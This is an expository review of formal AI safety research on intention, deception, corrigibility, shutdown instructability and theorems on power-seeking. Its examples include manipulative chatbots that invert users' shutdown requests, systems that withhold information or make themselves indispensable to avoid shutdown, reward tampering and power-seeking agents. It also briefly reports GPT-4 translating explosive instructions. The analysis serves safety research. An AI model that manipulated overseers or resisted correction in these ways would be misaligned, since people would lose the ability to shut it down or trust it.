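*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses causal influence diagrams to define when an effect is an agent's reason for acting. An instrumental control incentive on users' opinions, for example, isn't enough to show that a content recommender chose a post because it would polarise people. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses the same diagrams to define a form of corrigibility, which also involves intention because people want to know whether a system is trying to avoid correction.

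### Intention as a reason for acting

Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them. Ward and colleagues generalise from cases like this to say that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also certain to cause the outcome.

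Their example of a side effect is the destruction of Alice's car when Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the insurer pays 100 for a garage worth 60 to Bob, and that he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire earns him 40, and doing nothing earns him 0. The table shows what doing nothing would earn him if one effect of his action were certain to happen anyway.

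| Effect that happens anyway | Bob's utility if he does nothing | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 100 | yes |
| The garage burns, so the insurer pays | 40 | yes |
| Alice's car burns | 0 | no |

Bob intends the garage to burn because the fire brings the payment, even though the fire itself is a loss to him. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows the fire will destroy it. The definition leaves out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance.

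Formally, the agent follows a policy π in a causal model that represents its own beliefs. A setting is one way that all the noise in the model could turn out. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each of these variables (with e among those for O), and an alternative policy π̂ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held at its values under π in those settings].

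The definition requires that no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. Without this requirement, we could add Alice's car to the insurance payment, and the pair would still meet the definition. Y can contain several variables because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help others, impress friends and pay less tax, but keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits.

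The settings matter because some outcomes happen by luck. Suppose a program earns reward while a user watches videos, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The program doesn't intend the user to "watch" in those settings, because the sleeping user would have "watched" whatever the program showed.

Ward and colleagues built on the work of Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who compared an agent's policy with a set of alternatives in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under the 2018 definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable, its policy makes the outcome possible, and no outcome would be better for it. If the program earns most when the user falls asleep, this definition wrongly implies that it intends the user to watch while asleep, which it can't influence,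 but not when an addictive video keeps them awake. Under Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

### Whether the recommender intends to polarise its users

Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, so we need the equations to distinguish them. An instrumental control incentive applies to a variable under optimal policies, while intention applies to a particular outcome of the policy the agent actually follows. For example, a surgical robot operating on a dying patient may have an incentive to control whether the patient survives, but of the two outcomes it intends only that the patient lives, even if the operation fails.

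We can apply the definition to the earlier recommender, whose political post polarises a user with probability 0.6. The result depends on how polarised users respond to apolitical posts, which the earlier example left open. The last column gives the expected clicks on the apolitical post if the same users became polarised anyway.

| Users' behaviour | Political post | Apolitical post | Apolitical post, with the same polarisation |
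|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers; polarised users click on any post with probability 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Original numbers; polarised users click more only on political posts | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Variant; polarised users click on any post with probability 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the program intends to polarise users, because the apolitical post would do at least as well if they became polarised anyway.

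Under the definition, the program in the second row does not intend to polarise users. Most people would say that it shows political posts in order to polarise them, since it would switch to the apolitical post without polarisation. The definition misses this because polarisation is useful only in combination with the political post, so guaranteeing it in advance doesn't make the apolitical post any better.

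In the third row, polarisation alone is not a sufficient reason, since 0.44 is less than 0.46. But suppose the modeller adds a variable for how often unpolarised users click on the post. If both variables are held at their values under the political post, the apolitical post gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46 clicks, and holding only one of them is not enough. The program then counts as intending polarisation, as one of two reasons, although it would show the political post even if the post polarised nobody.

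The questions "would the system still do this if the outcome were guaranteed?" and "would it still do this if the outcome were impossible?" can have different answers. Kenton and colleagues' informal test is closer to the second. Someone who wants to know whether a recommender is trying to change its users should ask both.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

An AI system's beliefs are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Under this definition, an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system is optimal after every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for strictly higher utility.

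The researchers applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end ignored a coin directly in front of it and kept running, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course for the coin, so it passed the test for intending to get it. Applying the full definition would have required checking every minimal set of outcomes, which the researchers considered infeasible.

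They also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" unprompted, but carried on when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first hinted at monkeys and then moved on. These were individual conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliably even GPT-4 behaved this way.

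The method can mislead. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. Editing a prompt to secure an outcome also gives the model new information, and the test can't show which of the two changed its behaviour.

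Ward and co-authors had used a related definition of intention in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (NeurIPS 2023), which defines deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes something if it acts as it would after observing that it was true. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the approach with a defender that is usually strong but occasionally weak. The defender always stands its ground, and an attacker who can't see its strength attacks only if the defender retreats. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the defender would be content to retreat when weak. It therefore stands its ground intending to prevent an attack, and when it is weak, it deceives the attacker.

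### Three meanings of corrigibility

The 2015 paper by Soares and co-authors listed four requirements for a corrigible system, which Carey and Everitt quote:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken.
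4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it builds new systems.

Paul Christiano used "corrigible" more broadly in a 2017 essay, to describe a system that helps its overseers to stay informed, correct its mistakes and remain in effective control. Such a system switches off when they press the button because that is what they want at the time, so designers don't have to balance its incentives to make it indifferent to the button. He also expected an approximately corrigible system to become more corrigible. Even if it only roughly understood its overseers' preferences, it could tell that they would like it to understand them better, so it would help to remove its own errors. He compared this to a broad basin, in which a system that starts slightly off rolls back towards the bottom.

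Alexander Turner argued in 2020 that corrigibility is a means to something simpler, which he called non-obstruction. Consider a set of goals that a person might have. An AI system is non-obstructive if, for every goal P in the set,

value the person can attain for P with the system on ≥ value they can attain for P with it off.

Turner used this to separate corrigibility from good outcomes. A system that hurts a random person every day but never resists shutdown is corrigible. A system that nobody can correct, but that leaves people better able to achieve whatever they might want, is non-obstructive. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might still be the only way to be non-obstructive.

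### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt reduce the problem to a single shutdown request. Their diagram contains the path D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. The system acts (D₁), the human requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, and the system responds (D₂). S records whether the system and any systems it has created shut down (S = 0 if they do), and U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

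- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the human requests it, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human always requests shutdown when, given what they can see, their expected utility is lower if the system follows its policy than if it shuts down.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average, so E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.

The last condition prevents a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. A vigilant human asks the system to stop whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, and the system obeys. So the human does at least as well overall as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

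Shutdown instructability is a strict standard because it doesn't let an agent resist shutdown for a while or influence the decision inappropriately. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that its own definition of not resisting shutdown allows both, as long as the agent shuts down later.

Someone who can't supervise a system constantly may instead prefer shutdown alignment, which requires the system to shut down whenever a vigilant human would need to ask it to, whether or not anyone asks. A system that has shut down can't do worse than shutting down, so this amounts to requiring that the human never expects, given what they can see, to be worse off than if the system had shut down.

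### A chatbot on which the definitions disagree

Carey and Everitt model a chatbot whose users want to continue the conversation half the time. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who wants to and −1 to one who doesn't, and ending the conversation is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate users, which reverses their request. One policy obeys users without manipulating them, and the other manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask.

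| User | Respect and obey | Manipulate and invert |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to talk | doesn't ask to stop; chat continues (1) | asks to stop; chat continues (1) |
| Wants to stop | asks to stop; chat ends (0) | doesn't ask to stop; chat ends (0) |

Both policies have an expected utility of 0.5 and are shutdown aligned, but only the first is shutdown instructable. The manipulative chatbot fails because it is disobedient, as it would continue if someone forced a request to stop. It manipulates everyone but does not violate vigilance. A user who wants to stop but doesn't ask still counts as vigilant, since the chatbot is going to end the conversation anyway.

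The difference matters if users' values change. Suppose they care only about being obeyed, so that a conversation is worth −1 if it continues after they ask to stop and 1 if it continues when they haven't asked. The obedient chatbot still scores 0.5. The manipulative one continues only when users ask it to stop, so it scores −0.5, which is worse than shutting down.

### What happened to non-obstruction

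Carey and Everitt used this kind of change to test Turner's and Dennis's ideas. They call a policy non-obstructive if, after changes to the human's values and behaviour, the human does at least as well as if the system had shut down. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. This result partly confirms Dennis's conjecture. The manipulative chatbot example shows that shutdown alignment is not enough.

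Turner compared turning a system on with leaving it off, but Carey and Everitt's theorem compares letting it continue with shutting it down after it has already acted. Suppose a program takes over a company's payroll and deletes the old records. Keeping it then costs the company 5, and shutting it down costs 10. Keeping it is better than shutting it down, so the program can count as non-obstructive in the theorem's sense. By Turner's comparison, it obstructs the company, which would have been better off never turning it on. Carey and Everitt observe that non-obstruction lets a system make itself indispensable, but this loophole comes from their choice of later shutdown as the baseline.

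### Which proposals meet which conditions

The paper assesses three earlier methods and proposes one of its own. Utility indifference pays the system a compensating reward if it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking one. Causal indifference has the system plan for both possible instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it gets:

maximise E[task reward given do(H = 1)] + E[shutdown reward given do(H = 0)].

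Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the assistance game from the discussion of Algorithm 2.

| Method | What it achieves | Main assumptions | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | a weaker form, which covers only requests that actually arise | indifference ensures vigilance; the system can always still obey | it may build other systems that don't shut down |
| Causal indifference | shutdown instructability | indifference ensures vigilance and caution; some policy is obedient | it has no reason to inform the human properly |
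| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | shutdown alignment | the system knows the human's preferences and what they see | it may overrule a request if its model of the human is wrong |
| Constrained optimisation | shutdown instructability | some policy meets all three conditions | designers must specify vigilance and caution |

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that indifference ensures vigilance. In one counterexample, manipulating people earns a program some extra reward and stops some of them from requesting a shutdown they want. Under both indifference methods, the program manipulates people and then obeys whatever request it receives. The human's expected utility is −1/4, so shutting down would have been better. Neither program manipulates people to avoid shutdown, but the effect on the human is the same as if it did.

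In a counterexample for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person has three possible preferences and a program can distort how they report them. If the program is confident in its model of the distortion, it will manipulate the person and decode the distorted report. If that model is wrong, the person's expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if the program had followed their undistorted report.

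The new method, constrained optimisation, maximises a reward subject to the three conditions. It works by construction, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had this function could simply maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalising actions that are hard to reverse. They leave open whether any of them would come close enough to ensuring vigilance.

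### What the formal version keeps and drops

Shutdown instructability keeps most of Soares and co-authors' list, at least as it applies to shutdown. Obedience covers turning the system off, and because S includes any systems it has created, the system must also keep the shutdown mechanism working and not build successors that ignore it. Shutdown instructability doesn't cover other corrections, such as changing a system's goals.

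It keeps much less of the ban on manipulation. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall effect was good. They claim that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot withhold information to avoid shutdown, but this seems too strong. Suppose a program knows whether its plan is good (worth 1, with probability 0.7) or bad (worth −1, with probability 0.3) and tells the user nothing. With no further information, the user expects 0.4 from letting it continue. They therefore count as vigilant without requesting shutdown, and if the program would obey a request and stopping it costs nothing, it is shutdown instructable. Had it told the user the truth, they would have stopped the bad plans and expected 0.7. (These numbers are illustrative.)

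Carey and Everitt's definition also drops intention. Soares and co-authors wrote that a system must not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers, but Carey and Everitt say that formalising this directly would probably require a definition of intent. They chose a behavioural definition because it is easier to test and doesn't require access to a system's internals. Ward and colleagues' later definition of intention could partly fill the gap, since it can express that a program acts in order to prevent a request, but it wouldn't cover the programs in the first counterexample, which manipulate for other reasons.

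The formal definition keeps little of what Christiano meant by corrigibility. The property belongs to a system and a particular human together, and it requires vigilance with probability 1. Christiano's central claim was about roughly corrigible systems that become more corrigible over time, a process that a definition with a single request can't represent.

The disagreement over what counts as *improper* influence is therefore now about the human's utility function and the information they have when they decide.

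### Formal work since 2025

Writers still disagree about how much the term "corrigibility" should cover. Max Harms argued that corrigibility should be the sole objective of a potentially superintelligent system, and catalogued the properties it would involve. *Simplifying Corrigibility* instead reduces the concept to a bare minimum and tries to solve that.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley also works on a narrower problem. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he requires, among other things, that an agent shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The paper restricts these requirements to specified circumstances and drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Shutdown instructability has no such ban either, so a program that frightened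 its user into always requesting shutdown could satisfy all three of the definition's conditions.

Thornley's "Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency" (2025) proposes an agent that, as *The Veto Variable* describes it, has incomplete preferences and is neutral between trajectories of different lengths. The agent therefore doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one as such. Unlike cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal.

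*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of its criteria, which it bases on Soares and co-authors' list, across a class of decision problems. In these problems, the agent can shut down, after which its reward is 0 forever. It can also tamper with its reward so that every later reward is more than twice the best it could otherwise earn, which makes tampering attractive to any agent that maximises total reward. The result applies to agents that value the rewards they receive after tampering, which current-reward-function optimisation, one of the earlier remedies for reward tampering, is designed to prevent.

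*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the training signal for an existing goal. The new signal scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system rejected any updates, so actually rejecting them gains nothing. The method applies to any goal, whereas the results on deferring to humans in assistance games require a system that is trying to maximise a human's utility. The paper reports that, in tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. But removing a system's reason to resist an update doesn't by itself give it a reason to tell its engineers that it needs one, which is the weakness that Carey and Everitt found in causal indifference.

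## The formal definition of power and the theorems on power-seeking

Work on corrigibility usually starts from the worry that an AI system would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal was. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally that it would. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of this claim. The final version of the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Rohin Shah co-authored it, but the theorems don't conflict with his earlier doubts about goals, because they assume that the agent already has a reward function and pursues it perfectly.

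### An earlier model with resources built in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already attempted a formalization in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent needs resources to act in them. Some actions yield more resources than they use up. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and always chooses a strategy that maximizes the total.

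Their main theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If taking resources from the region yields at least as much as it uses, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, as long as the region matters less to it than what it stands to gain elsewhere.

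They illustrate this with a toy universe whose regions are rows of m cells, each set to 0 or 1 or burnt out. The agent can burn a cell, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a cell. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. Suppose people live in a region where 1s are worth nothing to the agent, and the other regions start with at least m zeros between them. Every optimal strategy then burns all of the people's cells or all but one. If two of the people's cells were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If no zeros remained elsewhere, the agent must have burnt at least one of the original zeros for energy, and it would have done better to burn one of the people's cells instead.

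Giving the region some weight doesn't protect the people either, because the agent then turns some of their cells to 1 and burns most of the rest, regardless of how the people wanted them arranged.

A forum post, *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, called this a proof of instrumental convergence within "a reasonable toy model". Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their agent is a perfect maximiser outside its environment, which makes the agent's destruction awkward to represent. The modeller also has to specify in advance what the resources are and which actions produce them.

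### Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues' theorems use Markov decision processes, a different formalism from causal influence diagrams, and don't require anyone to label a resource. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it is in that state. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. The optimal value V\*(s, γ) is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can earn from state s, and an optimal policy earns it from every state.

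With an influence diagram, the modeller fixes the utility and asks which variables the agent could benefit from influencing. Turner and colleagues instead ask which actions are optimal in a fixed environment as the reward function varies.

Their running example has a starting state with three exits. (The names here are simpler than the paper's symbols.)

- One exit leads to Off, which the agent can never leave.
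- The left exit leads to a pair of states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 for as long as it likes, but from L2 it must return to L1 at the next step.
- The right exit leads to another pair, R1 and R2. The agent can stay in either or move between them.

### POWER and its two adjustments

Philosophers often describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If a reward function represents a goal, V\* measures how well the agent can achieve it from a given state. Averaging V\* over many reward functions gives a first measure of power, which Turner and colleagues then adjust:

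POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The expectation is over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The future steps have a combined weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor (1 − γ)/γ cancels this weight, turning the total into an average per step.

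Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in Off receives Off's reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2.

An agent in R1 can move to whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward and stay there. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3.

L1 is in between. If L1 has the higher reward, the agent stays. If L2 does, the agent alternates between them, because it can't stay in L2. Either way, it gets the higher reward at the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, and L1's reward at the steps between. These average 2/3 and 1/2. Weighting them by the discount rate gives

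POWER(L1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

| State | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An impatient agent is nearly as well off in L1 as in R1, since it cares mostly about the next step. A patient agent loses more by having to leave L2 every time.

Turner and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. For a patient agent, then, large losses of POWER come from steps it can't quickly undo.

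An older measure called empowerment uses information theory. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. This requires choosing n, and in one of Turner and colleagues' examples the result keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even. POWER uses the discount rate γ instead of n, and its value converges as γ approaches 1.

POWER can also give odd results, because it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win. An appendix to the paper therefore defines a version that depends on the policies the agent actually knows. Its example has five possible end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER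 of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach three of the end states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning, even if its environment doesn't change.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Which action does so depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, then Off has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. To say that going right "tends" to seek power, Turner and colleagues needed an argument that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution.

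### The permutation argument

The argument relies on a symmetry in the environment. If we relabel L1 as R1 and L2 as R2, the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and it can also stay in R2.

Take any reward function R under which going left is better than going right. Let R′ be the same function with the rewards of the two sides swapped. The proof that going right is better under R′ has four steps:

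1. Whatever the agent did on the left under R, it can copy on the right under R′ and earn the same rewards. So the right is worth at least as much under R′ as the left was under R.
2. Under R′ the left has the rewards that the right had under R, but the agent can't do anything there that it couldn't have done on the right. So the left is worth no more under R′ than the right was under R.
3. The left was better under R. Putting this together with the first two steps, the right is better under R′.
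4. Swapping the rewards back recovers R, so no two reward functions lead to the same R′.

Every reward function that favours the left is therefore paired with a different one that favours the right, but some that favour the right are paired with others that also favour the right. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and the rewards in L1, L2, R1 and R2 are 3, 2, 1 and 4. Going right is better, because the agent can stay in R2 and earn 4. After the swap, the rewards are 1, 4, 3 and 2. The agent can't stay in L2, and alternating between L1 and L2 earns an average of only 2.5. Going right is still better, because the agent can stay in R1 and earn 3.

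There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among these states. Going right is better in 14 of them, going left is better in 8, and the remaining 2 are ties.

The same argument works for POWER and for distributions of reward functions. It requires an exact copy, and the agent must have no other routes to the states on each side. Turner and colleagues say these symmetry conditions are hard to satisfy.

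### What "most reward functions" means

A permutation of a reward function reassigns its rewards among the states. In the theorems, "most" means that for *every* reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the one action as favour the other, not counting ties.

This may not be a majority. If one of the four states has a reward of 1 and the other three have 0, two of the four arrangements favour left and two favour right. The theorem still holds, because it only requires that at least as many arrangements favour right as left. The result is stronger if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Permuting the states then leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so right is at least as likely as left to be optimal under that distribution itself.

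The count gives every permutation equal weight, so it doesn't measure how likely engineers are to choose a given goal, or how likely training is to produce it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such theorems don't establish a form of instrumental convergence strong enough to support arguments about existential risk.

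### Shutdown and long-run average reward

A looser condition is enough for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, which corresponds to letting γ approach 1. The rewards it collects on the way don't affect that average, so only the state or cycle where it ends up matters. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of these end points contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set overlaps with the remaining end points, then most reward functions (in the sense above) make it optimal to end up in the larger set.

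Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. In the running example, the agent could instead settle in L1, R1 or R2, or alternate between L1 and L2. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, Off has the highest long-run average reward in about 24 per cent of draws. If there were 1,000 states in which the agent could settle, and no cycles worth following, shutdown would be best in only one draw in 1,000.

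Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but vary the reward function. A player next to a ghost can either die at once and reach a single "game over" screen, or escape and still be able to reach thousands of other outcomes. Escaping is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

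The theorem concerns only where the agent ends up. A robot that could idle anywhere in a room will tend not to settle at the exact centre, but it may well pass through it. An agent can't pass through shutdown in the same way, because once it enters that state it stays there.

The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the model distinguished 1,000 ways of being off, perhaps by the last line in the machine's log, and only three ways of staying on. The set of off states would then contain a copy of the set of on states, and the theorem would imply a tendency towards shutdown. Ignoring the differences between off states because nobody cares about the last line of a log could be reasonable, but it requires a judgement about which goals matter, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

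### When the more powerful option isn't optimal

If power is the ability to achieve goals, it may seem true by definition that an optimal agent seeks it. Turner and colleagues show that this is wrong. In one of their environments, the agent chooses between going north and going north-east. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ approaching 1, the two actions compare as follows:

| Action | POWER of the state it leads to | Probability that the action is optimal |
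|---|---|---|
| North | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| North-east | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The northern state has higher POWER because the agent can end up anywhere from there that it could from the north-eastern state, and it has another option as well. But for most reward functions, going north is a detour. Similarly, a commuter could reach more places from the airport, but most errands don't require going there.

The two measures can rank states differently because POWER is an average. A state can have a high average because it is very valuable for a minority of goals, while another state is slightly better for the majority. The theorems therefore guarantee that an action tends to be both optimal and power-seeking only at certain forks, where the two choices lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

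Christian Tarsney later studied similar questions without rewards or discounting in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He considers agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes, and treats every permutation of a utility function as equally likely. In one example, going up gives the agent a single lottery, and going down lets it choose between two.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
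|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the upper lottery becomes the first lower one. Going down therefore offers a relabelled copy of what going up offers, plus a second lottery. But compared with the upper lottery, both lower ones move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. The agent should go down if it prefers outcome 2 and up if it prefers outcome 1. Each preference is equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make a random agent more likely to go down.

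Tarsney gets firmer results from stricter definitions of power. If one option keeps available every lottery that another does, without relabelling, and adds more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. However, real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that if agents tend to seek power under a given definition, that definition cannot rank every pair of options, so in many situations the tendency cannot be used to predict what an agent will choose. He expects the tendency to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

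### Retargetability in place of optimality

Real AI systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore dropped that assumption. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome from a given set. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that

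p(A given θ) > p(B given θ) implies p(B given φ·θ) > p(A given φ·θ),

where φ·θ is the permuted parameter. In other words, the same change of parameter always redirects the procedure from A to B.

Often several permutations have this effect. If n permutations do, and they never produce the same parameter twice, then among the permutations of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The 2021 paper left open whether more symmetries imply a stronger tendency, and this theorem shows that they do.

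In a simplified Pac-Man, the player either dies to a ghost or survives to eat an apple or a cherry. A is death, and B contains the two fruits. The table shows what four decision procedures choose for every way of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The maximiser picks the best outcome, and the minimiser picks the worst. The Boltzmann procedure picks each outcome with a probability that rises exponentially with its utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

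| Apple, cherry, ghost | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, chance of survival | Satisficer, chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | survives | dies | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | survives | survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | survives | dies | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | dies | survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | survives | survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | dies | survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |

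For the maximiser, the ghost is best in the fourth and sixth rows. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple turns these rows into the second and first respectively, and swapping those of the ghost and the cherry turns them into the third and fifth. Each row in which the player dies therefore leads to two different rows in which it survives, so n is 2, and the player survives in four rows and dies in two. The minimiser also survives in four rows, even though it picks the worst outcome. The paper's caption gives the same two-thirds majority for all four procedures, but the satisficer favours survival in only two rows, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because no row favours death.

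Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure that always chooses the ghost, whatever its parameter, and so is not retargetable. But their definition is broader than its name suggests. A procedure that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random avoids the ghost two thirds of the time. Because it never favours the ghost, it meets the definition automatically, even though nobody can redirect it to anything. Flint had earlier used the word differently, for systems that a small change would give a new target.

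The direction of the tendency also depends on what the parameter assigns value to. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the parameter assigns rewards to moves, a procedure that picks the move with the highest reward will usually get the player killed, because four of the five moves lead to death. If the parameter assigns rewards to final outcomes, a procedure that picks the best outcome will usually have the player climb down, because most outcomes are available only to a living player.

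Turner and Tadepalli also use the game to connect retargetability with skill. The first room contains a key, and other rooms contain a sword. DQN, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any reward for collecting items, so changing the reward cannot redirect it to the sword. A better algorithm that had learned to reach the sword might stay for the key when the key was worth more, and leave for the sword if engineers swapped the two rewards. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because engineers value methods that can train systems for many different tasks.

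## Whether the power-seeking theorems apply to trained AI systems

The 2021 theorems concern agents that pursue a given reward function perfectly, and the theorems count every permutation of that function equally. Engineers choose a reward function rather than drawing one at random, and they run a learning algorithm for a limited time, so the resulting policy may not be optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this gap and wrote that they expected future work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

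### Turner's later assessment

Turner himself became one of the critics. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his forum post about the theorems, in which he called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and referred readers to his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target".

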